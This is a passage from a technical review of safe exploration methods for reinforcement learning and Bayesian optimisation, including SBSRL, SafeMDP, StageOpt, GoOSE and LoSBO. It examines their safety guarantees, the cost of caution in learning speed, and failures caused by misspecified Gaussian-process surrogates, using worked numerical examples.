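"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than it had for the rover. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the agent uses during learning keeps the expected total cost of an episode within the limit. The cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit.

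The number of functions needed for the proof is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where d is the number of coordinates of the state. The term exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a random function from a zero-mean GP stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The factor exp(−B²/2) allows for true dynamics that lie some way from the prior mean. The probability of a close match has to hold in every coordinate at once, which is why d multiplies the exponent.

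Suppose that B = 1, δ = 0.05 and exp(−φ(ζ)) = 1%. The agent needs about 490 functions with one coordinate, 81,000 with two and about 2.2 billion with four. Increasing B has an even stronger effect. With B = 20, the value Jagdt and colleagues use for their pendulum, one coordinate would require about 10⁸⁹ functions.

A larger ζ makes a match more likely and so reduces M, but it also increases the safety margin, which is

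ζ · √d · T² · C / σ.

Here T is the number of steps in an episode, C is the maximum cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the random disturbance at each step. For d = 2, T = 50, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, a ζ of only 0.001 gives a margin of 35, when an episode can cost at most 50 in total. The designer would probably have to choose a smaller ζ, which raises M again.

Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can require a very large number of functions, but they used 30 in their GP experiments. At δ = 0.05, 30 is enough only if each function has at least a 9.5% chance of being within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. They also set a smaller safety margin by experiment. Their results therefore test the idea of checking several possible versions of the dynamics, but not the guarantee.

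### How SBSRL starts, stops and performs

SBSRL needs a counterpart to the safe seed. The designer must know at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, under all dynamics that the prior allows. The prior knowledge behind this policy can come from a simulator or earlier data.

To keep the agent learning, SBSRL also requires the surrogate's uncertainty, summed along the trajectory given by the mean prediction, to reach a set threshold. When no safe policy meets this condition, the surrogate can already predict the effects of every policy the agent may use, and exploration ends. Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is then nearly as good as the best one the agent could reach from its starting policies through small changes that maintain a safety margin throughout. As with SafeMDP, this comparison excludes better policies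 that the agent could reach only by crossing an unsafe region.

The GP version of SBSRL was tested on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. The cost was the angular speed in the first and the cart's distance from the centre in the second. Over five runs per task, SBSRL met the cost limit in every episode and achieved almost the best possible return. A version that checked only the mean prediction, ignoring the uncertainty, exceeded the limit in both tasks. This is good evidence that simulating several worlds helps even when there are far fewer than the theorem requires.

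In their main runs, Vignola and colleagues drew a new random error at every step instead of using functions that stay the same along a trajectory. They did this for speed and to match an earlier method called ActSafe, but the theory does not cover it. They compared this shortcut with two versions that use consistent functions. The shortcut had no violations, and neither did the version that kept its functions from the prior throughout, as in the proof. The other version drew new functions from the posterior in each episode and had small violations on the cart task, where the reported mean and spread match a single run out of five exceeding the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13. With so few runs, we can't tell which version is safest.

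The experiments also relaxed the theorem's safety condition. For each world in which a plan broke the limit, the planner subtracted from the return a penalty proportional to the size of the violation. It could therefore choose a plan with a small violation if the reward was high enough, which the theorem forbids.

The last test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a tyre obstacle. The program chose an action 60 times a second. Because of delays in the motors and sensors, it also needed several past measurements, which brought its input to 45 numbers. An exact GP would have been too slow, so Vignola and colleagues used five neural networks and treated each as one possible model of how the car moves. They trained the networks on recorded drives first and then let the car learn on the track. Over three runs, the car improved its return while keeping its cost, the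 kinetic energy lost in collisions, within the limit. A version that used only the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs. The proofs for GPs do not extend to the neural networks.

### A faster GP that keeps its guarantee

Replacing the GP with neural networks solves the speed problem but loses the proof. Jagdt and colleagues keep their uniform bound and make the GP faster by building its kernel from a limited number of sine and cosine waves.

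Many kernels, including the squared exponential, are equivalent to a mixture of waves of all frequencies. In a smooth kernel the high frequencies have very little weight, so leaving them out loses little accuracy. The unknown function then becomes a weighted sum of M known waves (M here is the number of waves, not of sampled worlds), and the agent only has to estimate M weights. The computation therefore grows with M³ instead of N³, where N is the number of readings. With 10,000 readings and 500 waves, M³ is 8,000 times smaller than N³.

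Other methods choose the frequencies at random or tune them to the data. Jagdt and colleagues place them on a fixed grid and keep those with the largest weights, so they can calculate how much the omitted waves could affect the result. Unlike a real system, a sum of waves on such a grid repeats itself after a certain distance. They set this distance to 1.2 times the width of the region of interest and show that, for a squared exponential kernel, the error from this repetition shrinks very fast as the distance increases.

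They use the faster GP in the model predictive controller of Koller and colleagues, with the same ellipsoids, terminal set and backup controller. If the bound holds, the system stays safe at all times with probability at least 1 − dδ, where d is the number of state coordinates. This guarantee covers every step of the actual trajectory, whereas SBSRL limits expected cost. Their pendulum has two coordinates and they set δ = 0.05, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at least 90%.

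The controller's equations for the simulated pendulum were accurate only near the upright position. At the edge of the region, 1.25 radians from upright, they overestimated the pull of gravity by about 32%, and the GPs had to learn the difference. The agent started with data from a small region around the upright position, which also served as the terminal set, and then looked for trajectories through uncertain states. In one test, it planned four steps of 0.05 seconds ahead and moved continuously. It collected about as much information with the faster GP as with an exact one, and stayed within the limits in the trajectories shown for both. In another test, the computing time per decision grew with the number of initial readings for the exact GP but barely changed for the faster one.

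Neither test shows an agent learning during one uninterrupted run, as a rover would have to, although the safety theorem also covers that case. In one test, the pendulum moved continuously, but the agent did not update the GPs with the new data. In the other, it did update them, but the simulator reset the pendulum after every step, so the agent could choose its next starting state freely.

Besides B, the theorem depends on kernel settings that Jagdt and colleagues had to estimate from the initial safe data and then kept fixed. That data covers a much smaller region than the agent explores. If the true error in the equations varies faster than these settings allow, the ellipsoids may be too small, and the controller could certify a plan that leaves the safe region.

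## How much learning speed does caution cost?

A larger width multiplier b makes each verdict safer but shortens the distance an agent can move before it has to measure again. Suppose the agent in the running example starts at position 0 and its goal is position 10, ten length scales away. Every reading is again 1, the surrogate uses only the latest reading, and the agent always steps to the edge of the certified set.

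| Width multiplier b | Length of a step | Measurements needed | Expected unsafe entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 13 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 22 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 33 | 0.04 |
| 6.1 | 0.13 | 79 | under 0.0000001 |

The last column is the sum of the risks the model assigns to each step before the agent takes it. With b = 1, for example, the agent takes 13 steps, each with a 15.9% risk. If errors at different steps were independent, the agent would cross without entering an unsafe state in 11% of cases with b = 1, 60% with b = 2 and 96% with b = 3.

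In this example, caution slows learning fairly little for the safety it adds. Raising b from 2 to 3 requires 50% more measurements but makes unsafe entries about 11 times rarer, because step length shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/b, while the tail probability of a Gaussian distribution shrinks much faster.

Some of these simplifications make the crossing look slower than it would be, and others make it look faster. A surrogate that uses all the readings allows longer steps. With b = 2, the second step would be 0.56 instead of 0.46. Lower readings shorten the steps. If every reading were 0.5, the crossing would take 45 measurements with b = 2 and 77 with b = 3. An agent also doesn't have to step to the edge. One that uses b = 1 but moves only 0.31 at a time runs the same risk as an agent with b = 3 and is just as slow.

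No algorithm can avoid all of this delay. In the earlier example, measurements are exact and the safety value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. If the true value is 1 everywhere, the agent can be certain of safety only up to 0.5 beyond its last measured position. An agent that accepts no risk therefore needs 20 measurements before it can enter position 10, however it chooses them. In general, it needs at least DL/m measurements to cover a distance D, where L is the steepness limit and m is the margin above the threshold. An agent that could ignore safety and jump to any position could measure position 10 straight away.

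### What else sets the speed

The bound on SafeMDP's measurements shows which other quantities matter. Leaving out the fact that some of them change during the run, it is roughly

t* ≈ C · N · b² · γ / ε²,

where N is the number of states the agent could reach safely from the seed, γ is the maximum information gain, ε is the required accuracy and C depends on the noise. The actual number may be far below this worst case, but the formula still shows where the measurements go.

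The accuracy ε has a strong effect because noise averages out slowly. In the running example with b = 2, the agent needs 4 readings at a position to narrow its confidence interval there to a width of 0.2, 16 for 0.1 and 64 for 0.05. The bound contains b² because it counts these repeated readings, and their number grows with the square of b. With b = 3, the agent needs 36 readings instead of 16 to reach a width of 0.1. The number of measurements in the crossing above grew more slowly, only about tripling from b = 1 to b = 3.

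A larger ε reduces the number of measurements needed but can also shrink the region the agent is guaranteed to explore. For example, if states on a line are 0.45 apart, L = 2 and the true safety value is 1 everywhere, the Lipschitz rule lets the agent admit a neighbour when 1 − ε − 0.9 ≥ 0, so ε can be at most 0.1. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent will classify the whole line as safe when ε = 0.05, but the guarantee covers only the seed when ε = 0.2.

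The kernel affects the number of measurements through γ. Turchetta and colleagues explain that when the kernel encodes less prior knowledge, the agent must be more careful and measure more. If the length scale in the running example were 0.5 instead of 1, every step would be half as long, and with b = 2 the agent would need 44 measurements to reach position 10.

The bound depends on the seed's size only through N, so two seeds that lead to the same region have the same bound, even if one already covers half of it. The bound has this weakness because it allows for one expansion per reachable state without subtracting the states that are safe from the start. In the running example, a seed that extended to position 5 would halve the number of measurements.

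The bound also counts only measurements, and a rover may drive a long way between two of them. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version that counts every time step by multiplying the bound by the diameter of the MDP. The diameter is the expected travel time, by the fastest route, between the two states that are farthest apart. On an open grid of 20 by 20 squares, it is 38 moves.

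Finally, learning speed depends on which certified state the agent measures next. In the Mars simulation, SafeMDP explored far more of the map than a version that ignored expanders. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues found in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that greedily choosing the measurement expected to enlarge the certified set the most can work badly. Their agent has to learn where its actions lead, using limits on how fast the outcomes can change instead of a GP, and it counts a state as safe if it can get back to the seed.

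Two one-dimensional simulations compared the greedy rule with one that picks the action expected to remove the most uncertainty about all other actions per move. In both, the greedy rule did well at first and then fell behind. In one simulation, a robot on hilly ground could safely explore from −6.6 to 6.6. The greedy robot reached −6.2 on the left but only 1.7 on the right, then stayed near the left edge for the rest of the 2,000-action run. It kept finding small possible gains there, partly because the program approximated the continuous line with a limited set of points. The uncertainty-based rule explored more of the line, since a measurement that doesn't enlarge the safe set now may help enlarge it later.

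### When caution stops learning altogether

Too much caution can stop the agent completely, rather than just slow it down, when the next state is a fixed distance away, like the next square on the rover's map. Suppose the states in the running example are 0.45 apart and the safety value at position 0 is 1. One reading of 1 is enough to certify the next state with b = 2, but no number of readings at position 0 is enough with b = 3. Even if the agent knew the value there exactly, it would predict a value of 0.90 at position 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.43. That prediction is only 2.11 standard deviations above the threshold, so the agent never leaves position 0 if b is larger than 2.11.

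If states were 0.3 apart, an agent with b = 3 could move again, but it would have to stop more often. Turchetta and colleagues ran into this problem when they tuned the kernel settings for the Mars rover. They note that, on a finer map, more cautious settings would also let the rover draw conclusions about neighbouring squares.

On a continuous line the agent can take shorter steps, but only if its current position passes the test. With the noise in the running example, a position passes after a single reading only if that reading is at least 0.1 times b, which is 0.2 for b = 2 and 0.61 for b = 6.1. If the true value is 0.2 and b = 6.1, the agent needs about ten readings before its current position passes, and even then it can move only a short distance.

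A comparison of optimisers by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, shows the same effect. One of them, constrained expected improvement, limits the risk of each measurement separately. To keep the total risk over 100 measurements at 10%, they set its limit at 0.1% per measurement, which corresponds to b = 3.1 for a Gaussian prediction. With that limit, it was too cautious to find the best option. The strict limit may not be the only reason, because unlike the two optimisers that did better, this one has no rule for deliberately enlarging the certified set.

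A designer can free a stuck agent by lowering the multiplier b, as one version of S.S. Explorer does over time, but violations then become more common. Other methods try to use fewer measurements without lowering the safety standard for entering a state.

### Expanding first and collecting reward later

Agents usually have some aim besides learning which states are safe. SafeOpt pursues both aims by measuring whichever promising option or expander has the widest confidence interval. This works well if one quantity describes both quality and safety. But if quality is a gripping force and safety is a temperature, the interval widths have different units, and which one SafeOpt measures can depend on the scale the designer uses.

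StageOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2018, separates expanding the certified set from optimizing within it. It first measures only expanders, until every expander's interval is narrower than ε, and then searches the certified set with GP-UCB. StageOpt gains speed because GP-UCB concentrates on options that might be good, whereas SafeOpt keeps measuring whatever is most uncertain. Both algorithms use the same test for entering a state, so the gain doesn't come from taking more risk.

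The simulations used 30 random combinations of a quality function and one or more safety functions, each with ten seeds and 100 measurements per run. StageOpt's certified set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found a good option sooner, though the two algorithms did about equally well in the simplest comparison, with one safety function. The paper graphs the difference but doesn't give an average saving.

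A clinical test showed more clearly how much the first stage delays improvement. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, StageOpt chose patterns for a 32-channel spinal stimulator to improve the grip of a patient with tetraplegia. It chose no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and its results clearly exceeded those of their own best pattern after about 400. The patient therefore spent most of the ten weeks on trials that had not yet produced a better treatment. Because the test involved only one patient, it can't show how much time StageOpt saved compared with another algorithm.

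SNO-MDP, the algorithm of Wachi and Sui, applies the same two stages to an agent that moves between states. It also addresses a weakness of StageOpt, which finishes mapping the boundary of the safe region even if nothing near the boundary could be worth having. Their stopping rule, called ES², checks whether further expansion could still increase the reward:

1. Assume that every state that might be safe is safe.
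2. Give each certified state its lowest plausible reward and each uncertified one its highest plausible reward.
3. Compute the best policy under these assumptions.
4. If this policy never leaves the certified set from any certified state, stop expanding and start collecting reward.

The assumptions favour exploration as much as the data allow. If the best plan under them still stays within the certified states, the agent has no reason to certify more. For example, if every certified state gives a reward of at least 0.8 per step and no state outside could give more than 0.7, the agent can stop expanding at once, even if half the map is still undecided.

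ES² is less useful when an undecided state could be very rewarding but is probably unsafe. Suppose the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and can earn 0.8 per step forever in certified states, which is worth 8. An undecided state that might give 2 per step forever is worth up to 20, so ES² keeps expanding the certified set even if that state has only a 20% chance of being safe. A second version, P-ES², multiplies the state's value by its chance of being safe. The state is then worth at most 4, which is less than 8, so the agent stops expanding the set. Wachi and Sui report that P-ES² performs better in practice, but their proof that the final policy is nearly optimal covers only ES². Both rules use the same safety test, and the agent enters only certified states.

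The theorem for ES² doesn't establish when the stopping condition will hold, so a designer can't calculate the saving in advance. The safety part, as printed, also mistakenly sets the width multiplier to the square root of Chowdhury and Gopalan's value, so a multiplier of 6.3 becomes 2.5. The result it relies on requires the full value, which would make an agent explore more slowly.

### Exploring only where it could pay

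An agent can also balance the two aims at every step. In 2018, Wachi, Sui and colleagues, in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeExpOpt-MDP, which uses one GP for safety and another for reward. It calculates the value of each possible move twice, once as if all undecided states were unsafe and once as if they were all safe. It then chooses the certified state with the highest value of

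(1 − η) · pessimistic value + η · optimistic value.

Suppose moving left is worth 6 whether the undecided states are assumed safe or unsafe, while moving right is worth 4 if they are assumed unsafe and 10 if they are assumed safe. With η = 0.5, moving right scores 7, so the agent goes right to learn more. With η = 0.2, it scores 5.2, so the agent goes left. If learning about safety can't change the achievable reward, the values under the two assumptions are equal and the agent has no incentive to explore.

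The tests used 100 random grids and two maps of Mars, with b = 1.41. The reward on the random grids is relative to that of an agent that knows everything in advance.

| Agent | Reward, random grids | Share of grid explored | Reward, first Mars map | Reward, second Mars map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 | 7.4% | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel's method | 0.740 | 8.6% | 29 | 45 |
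| SafeMDP | 0.701 | 10.6% | 5 | 0 |
| Knows which states are safe | 0.841 | – | 48 | 78 |
| Knows safety and rewards | 1.000 | – | 63 | 458 |

SafeExpOpt-MDP earned more reward than SafeMDP while exploring less. SafeMDP explores without regard to reward, so its low scores are unsurprising on the Mars maps, where only one area gave any reward. On the random grids, SafeExpOpt-MDP's lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is small compared with the spread between runs (about 0.2) and could be partly chance.

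Compared with the agent in the table that knew which states were safe, SafeExpOpt-MDP earned 8% less reward on the random grids, 25% less on the first Mars map and 14% less on the second. Not knowing where the rewards were had a much larger effect on the second Mars map, where the agent that knew only the safe states earned 78 out of a possible 458. These figures are for a small multiplier, and a more cautious agent would probably have earned less.

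Wachi and colleagues proved that the values the algorithm calculates become accurate in the long run, but not that the agent will certify every state it needs. GoOSE provides that guarantee while investigating only the states that matter to another algorithm's proposal. If the goal in the running example is position 10, SafeMDP also sends the agent left, because the expanders there are just as uncertain. GoOSE ranks undecided states by how promising a route to the goal through them looks, and measures the certified states that could help to certify the highest-ranked ones, so it is unlikely to send the agent left.

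Turchetta and colleagues proved that GoOSE is safe with any ranking, and that its worst case has the same form as SafeMDP's. It reaches that worst case only if the proposals require it to explore everything. On 800 simulated grids, SafeMDP needed 2.5 times as many measurements as GoOSE to find a first safe path to a goal. The researchers also ran 64 tests on maps from 16 places on Mars. The table shows the averages relative to SafeMDP.

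| Relative to SafeMDP | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first safe path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of travel during exploration | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SafeMDP cannot use a goal, so much of the 70% saving comes from having one. GoOSE needed about a fifth fewer measurements than SafeExpOpt-MDP, which does use the goal, but it required 18 times as much travel. A rover with a limited battery might do better with SafeExpOpt-MDP, although that algorithm might never find a path that exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest giving distant states a lower priority in GoOSE to reduce travel. They also fitted the kernel settings for each map to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places, which on Mars would have to come from something like satellite images. All three algorithms therefore began with knowledge that a rover without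 such images would lack.

GoOSE also found good options faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt in a Bayesian optimisation test, especially with two dimensions, where the boundary of the safe region is longer. The test favoured GoOSE because the same function measured both quality and safety. The best option then has the largest safety margin, so measurements near the boundary help only if they expand the safe region towards a higher peak. If the best options were close to the boundary, as they are for a machine that works best near its temperature limit, GoOSE would have to explore much of the same region as SafeOpt and StageOpt.

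### How fast a certified set grew in 2026

*Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, a process-control study from May 2026, tracked how the set of certified states grew as a controller learned. The controller has a linear approximation of the process and uses a GP to learn the rest. The method certifies states with a Lyapunov function, much like that of Berkenkamp and colleagues, except that a state passes if any available action lowers the function fast enough.

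On a simulated system with two coordinates, the certified set grew by 27.7% over twelve iterations, from 3,993 to 5,098. Over the same period, the GP's average standard deviation fell by about 70%, and the system broke no limits. Nearly all the growth came between the third and fourth iterations, when the set grew from 3,900 to 4,958. The remaining eight iterations added 2,400 readings but enlarged the set by only 3%.

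The GP's reported accuracy is the same for the first three iterations and changes only at the fourth, seventh and tenth. This suggests that the controller refitted its model every three iterations. If so, the early delay came from that schedule rather than from caution. During the first three iterations, intervals that should have contained 95% of the test values contained only 37%. With well-calibrated intervals, the first set would probably have been smaller and the growth larger.

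If no available action passes the safety test, the controller may choose one that fails, at a penalty that rises with the size of the violation. This exception keeps the controller from getting stuck, but the safety theorem applies only when the exception isn't needed.

Computing time can limit learning too. In a second simulation, the controller had to keep the water in three connected tanks between 45% and 87% of their height, and it chose new valve settings every second. An exact GP was far too slow for this, taking 66.5 seconds per prediction. An approximation based on 20 representative points took about 0.03 seconds, with an average error roughly 10% larger. For one of the tanks, however, the approximation's 95% intervals contained only 83.5% of the true values, compared with 100% for the exact GP. A designer who uses the faster model would have to widen its intervals to make its safety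 judgments reliable again, and would then certify fewer states as safe.

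## When does a certified state turn out to be unsafe?

Even with a correct surrogate, a certified state has a small chance of being unsafe, up to a limit the designer sets in advance. Misspecification, a mismatch between the surrogate's assumptions and the real safety function or noise, is a more serious problem. The intervals can then miss the true safety value far more often than the designer intended, and σ does not reveal this because it is computed from the same wrong assumptions.

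### A length scale that is too long

Suppose the true length scale in the running example is 1, but the surrogate uses 2. After the first reading of 1 at position 0, the two length scales give these results:

| | Length scale 1 (correct) | Length scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| μ at distance 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| σ at distance 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Lower bound there with b = 2 | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| Probability that this position is unsafe | 3.4% | 0.014% |
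| Distance certified with b = 2 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

With the wrong length scale, the agent enters a position it should avoid and underestimates the risk by a factor of about 240. At the edge of its certified set, 0.92 away, the chance of being unsafe is 2.3% under the wrong model and 20% under the correct one.

Designers usually choose the length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the readings under the surrogate. Goodall's shield, for example, fits its length scales and variances this way. For n readings, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

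−½ yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + σₙ²I) − (n/2) ln 2π.

The first term is higher when the readings are plausible under the chosen settings. The second is higher when the settings allow only a narrow range of readings. For example, a long length scale narrows the range by making nearby readings almost equal.

An exploring agent starts with data from a small safe region, which the designer may have picked because little changes there. Suppose the agent takes one reading at position 0 and another at 0.2. If they differ by less than about 0.14, which noise alone could easily cause, the marginal likelihood is highest for an infinitely long length scale. With a true length scale of 1, the readings are this close about 44% of the time. In the fitted surrogate, the safety value is then the same everywhere, so two readings of 1 are enough to certify the whole line as safe.

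Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, explain that a small data set is often consistent with both short and long length scales. The likelihood then falls slowly from its maximum, and the true length scale may be much shorter than the fitted one.

Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt, their version of SafeOpt with a computed multiplier, using a length scale four times too long. They report safety violations in 12.57% of all runs but 9.43% of runs on the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the overall rate can't exceed the rate on the worst function, but both are far above the intended limit of 1%. A length scale five times too short made the algorithm explore less well. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference to performance.

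### Allowing for a range of length scales

Capone and colleagues' remedy is to use a range of plausible length scales instead of a single fitted value. The designer starts with a prior distribution over length scales, updates it with the readings, and finds a range that contains the true length scale with probability 1 − δ. The prediction μ still comes from the fitted length scale, but σ comes from the shortest one in the range. For a state with one coordinate, their bound on the prediction error is

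√(ℓ_long / ℓ_short) · (b + 2‖y‖/σₙ) · σ_short(x).

Here b is the largest multiplier the uniform bound would need for any known length scale in the range, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings. The term with ‖y‖ covers the difference between predictions from different length scales. If b keeps the failure probability below ρ for a known length scale, the whole bound holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

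Suppose the range in the running example is 0.5 to 2 and b = 2 would be enough. The combined multiplier is then 2 × (2 + 20) = 44, and the agent can't certify even position 0 after its first reading. Capone and colleagues acknowledge that their formula gives very large values. They allow a smaller ‖y‖ term if a direct comparison shows that the predictions hardly differ, and in their experiments they set the multiplier to 1.41.

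The experiments therefore test only the part of the method that takes σ from the shortest length scale. In the running example, with a fitted length scale of 2, a shortest plausible one of 0.5 and b = 2, this part alone reduces the certified distance from 0.92 to 0.26.

Capone and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary GP that uses the fitted settings and with a "fully Bayesian" GP that averages over many possible settings. The table shows how often test readings fell outside μ ± 1.41σ, which should happen about 16% of the time for a Gaussian prediction with the correct σ.

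| Data set and number of training readings | Fitted settings | Averaged settings | Shortest plausible length scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Atmospheric CO₂ at Mauna Loa, 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 97% | – | 1% |

The remedy helped in every row, though it only tied with averaging on the Mauna Loa data, and its intervals still missed about a third of the readings in the larger house-price data set. The length scale may not cause all the misses. According to the printed formula, the test compares noisy readings with an interval for the underlying function, so noise alone can cause a miss when σ is very small.

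The method also requires someone to choose a prior over length scales. Capone and colleagues found no direct equivalent for a fixed safety function with a bounded norm.

### A guessed bound on the norm

For a fixed safety function, the uniform guarantee requires an upper bound B on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that yields a numerical bound from what is realistically known about a machine. One formula writes the norm as a kind of energy that gives more weight to high frequencies. This helps explain what the norm measures, but an engineer rarely knows the frequencies of an unknown safety function.

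They also measured how often a fixed multiplier of 2 fails. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings for each, and checked whether the whole function stayed within μ ± 2σ. On average, it left the interval in 27% of cases. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for that average. The interval must therefore have failed almost every time for some functions and almost never for others, so a designer with only one machine can't rely on the average.

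A function can leave its interval without causing an unsafe measurement, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They tested it on 100 functions, each with a true norm of 10, using 10,000 runs of 20 measurements per function. The versions with a computed multiplier were supposed to keep the failure probability at or below 1%. In the table, "performance" is how far the final choice lies above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the best possible margin.

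| Rule | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier, b = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Computed multiplier, B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Computed multiplier, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Computed multiplier, B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

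With B = 2.5, the average failure rate is below 1%, but on one function the algorithm failed in more than one run out of eight. The worst case matters here because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function. In the running example, B = 2.5 would mean that the safety value can't fall from 1 to 0 within a distance of 0.42, but a function with norm 10 can do so within 0.1.

Setting B very high is also impractical. When B was twice the true norm, two-thirds of runs never started. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice as long as that safety depends on such a bound.

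### Relying on steepness instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, the algorithm in the last row of the table, which doesn't use the GP to judge safety. It admits a state x if some earlier reading y, taken at a state x₀, satisfies

y − E − L · d(x₀, x) ≥ h.

E is the largest possible measurement error and L is the Lipschitz constant, the limit on steepness. If both values are correct, every state the agent enters is certainly safe. In the running example, with L = 2 and E = 0.2, the agent can use the first reading of 1 to certify positions up to (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.40 away.

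LoSBO still uses the GP to choose which certified state to measure, so a wrong length scale or multiplier can waste measurements but can't make the agent enter an unsafe state. However, LoSBO loses some of the GP's benefit because it uses each reading separately when certifying states, so averaging many readings doesn't reduce the allowance for noise. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores everything it could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases.

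Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and E are unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that an agent can't safely estimate L by experiment, because it would have to take safe measurements before it knew L. But they argue that engineers can judge L from what they know about a machine, because L describes how fast a physical quantity changes. For example, a rover's designers might know how steep the terrain gets, but they are unlikely to know the terrain's RKHS norm.

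The experiment doesn't settle this dispute, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true functions and added 10%, which a real designer could not do. They showed that LoSBO works well when L is right, but they didn't test how often designers get L right.

### Estimating the norm from data

An agent could instead estimate the norm from its readings, for example by taking the norm of the smoothest function that passes through them. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out that this estimate is only a lower bound on the true norm, and that earlier attempts to derive an upper bound from it were heuristic.

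The running example shows why a lower bound isn't enough. After one exact reading of 1 at position 0, the estimated norm is 1. If the safety value is 0 at position 0.5, an exact reading there raises the estimate to 2.1. The agent discovers that the function is rough only by measuring the drop that the bound should have allowed for.

*PACSBO* (2024) estimates an upper bound from data instead of asking the designer for one, and Tokmak and colleagues developed a related method with a proof of safety. Their method repeats these steps after each measurement:

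1. Draw 1,000 random functions that match the readings so far, allowing for noise.
2. Calculate the norm of each function and put the norms in order.
3. Discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the largest one that remains as B.
4. Raise B if it is lower than a neural network's estimate or the value from the previous step.

As data accumulate, the random functions vary less and the norm estimate becomes tighter. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low only twice. In another test, on a function with norm 5, SafeOpt made unsafe measurements with an assumed norm bound of B = 1 and failed to find the best option with B = 25, while the new method stayed safe and found it. The new method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

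The proof assumes that the norms of the true function and of the random functions are drawn independently from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the distribution that produced the true function, so in effect their random functions are a Bayesian prior. The designer no longer has to guess B but must trust how the program generates functions. The 200 test functions came from a similar generator, so the test provides little evidence about a real machine whose safety function looks different.

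With the paper's settings, the theorem gives, with 99% confidence, about an 89% probability that an entire run is safe. That is a weak guarantee for an agent that must never fail, even if the assumption holds.

### A cliff edge

Some safety functions change abruptly. Suppose the safety value in the running example is 1 up to position 1 and then drops straight to −1. The agent measures 1 at positions 0, 0.4 and 0.8. For position 1.1, just past the drop, the GP predicts 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.21. The lower bound with b = 2 is 0.48, and the calculated probability of being unsafe is about 0.001%, so the agent moves there even though the true safety value is −1.

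A surrogate with a squared exponential kernel assigns probability zero to a discontinuous drop in safety, and readings taken before the drop can't raise that probability. Each safe reading there instead makes the agent more confident about the states past the drop. A larger multiplier on the surrogate's standard deviation only delays the mistake, because an agent that takes smaller steps and measures just before the drop will eventually certify a state just past it.

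The guarantees for a fixed function exclude jumps too. A function that falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.01 has a norm of at least 100. No finite B or L allows an immediate drop, so LoSBO would also fail at a cliff.

Even in a continuous system, safety can change almost abruptly with a small change in a parameter. Tokmak and colleagues describe a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a constant a at every step. With a = 0.9999 it slowly returns to rest, and with a = 1.0001 it moves away forever. After 100,000 steps, an initial distance of 1 has become 0.00005 in the first case and about 22,000 in the second. If the safety value depends on the final distance, this change of 0.0002 in a turns a safe setting into a very unsafe one.

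As with the robot arm that might hit an obstacle, the designer needs a quantity that changes gradually. Here, it could be the fraction by which the distance shrinks at each step, which barely changes between the two settings and crosses zero at a = 1. For a cliff, the distance to the edge would work if the rover has a camera or laser that can detect it. If no sensor can detect the danger in advance, the designer has to mark the dangerous area on the map beforehand.

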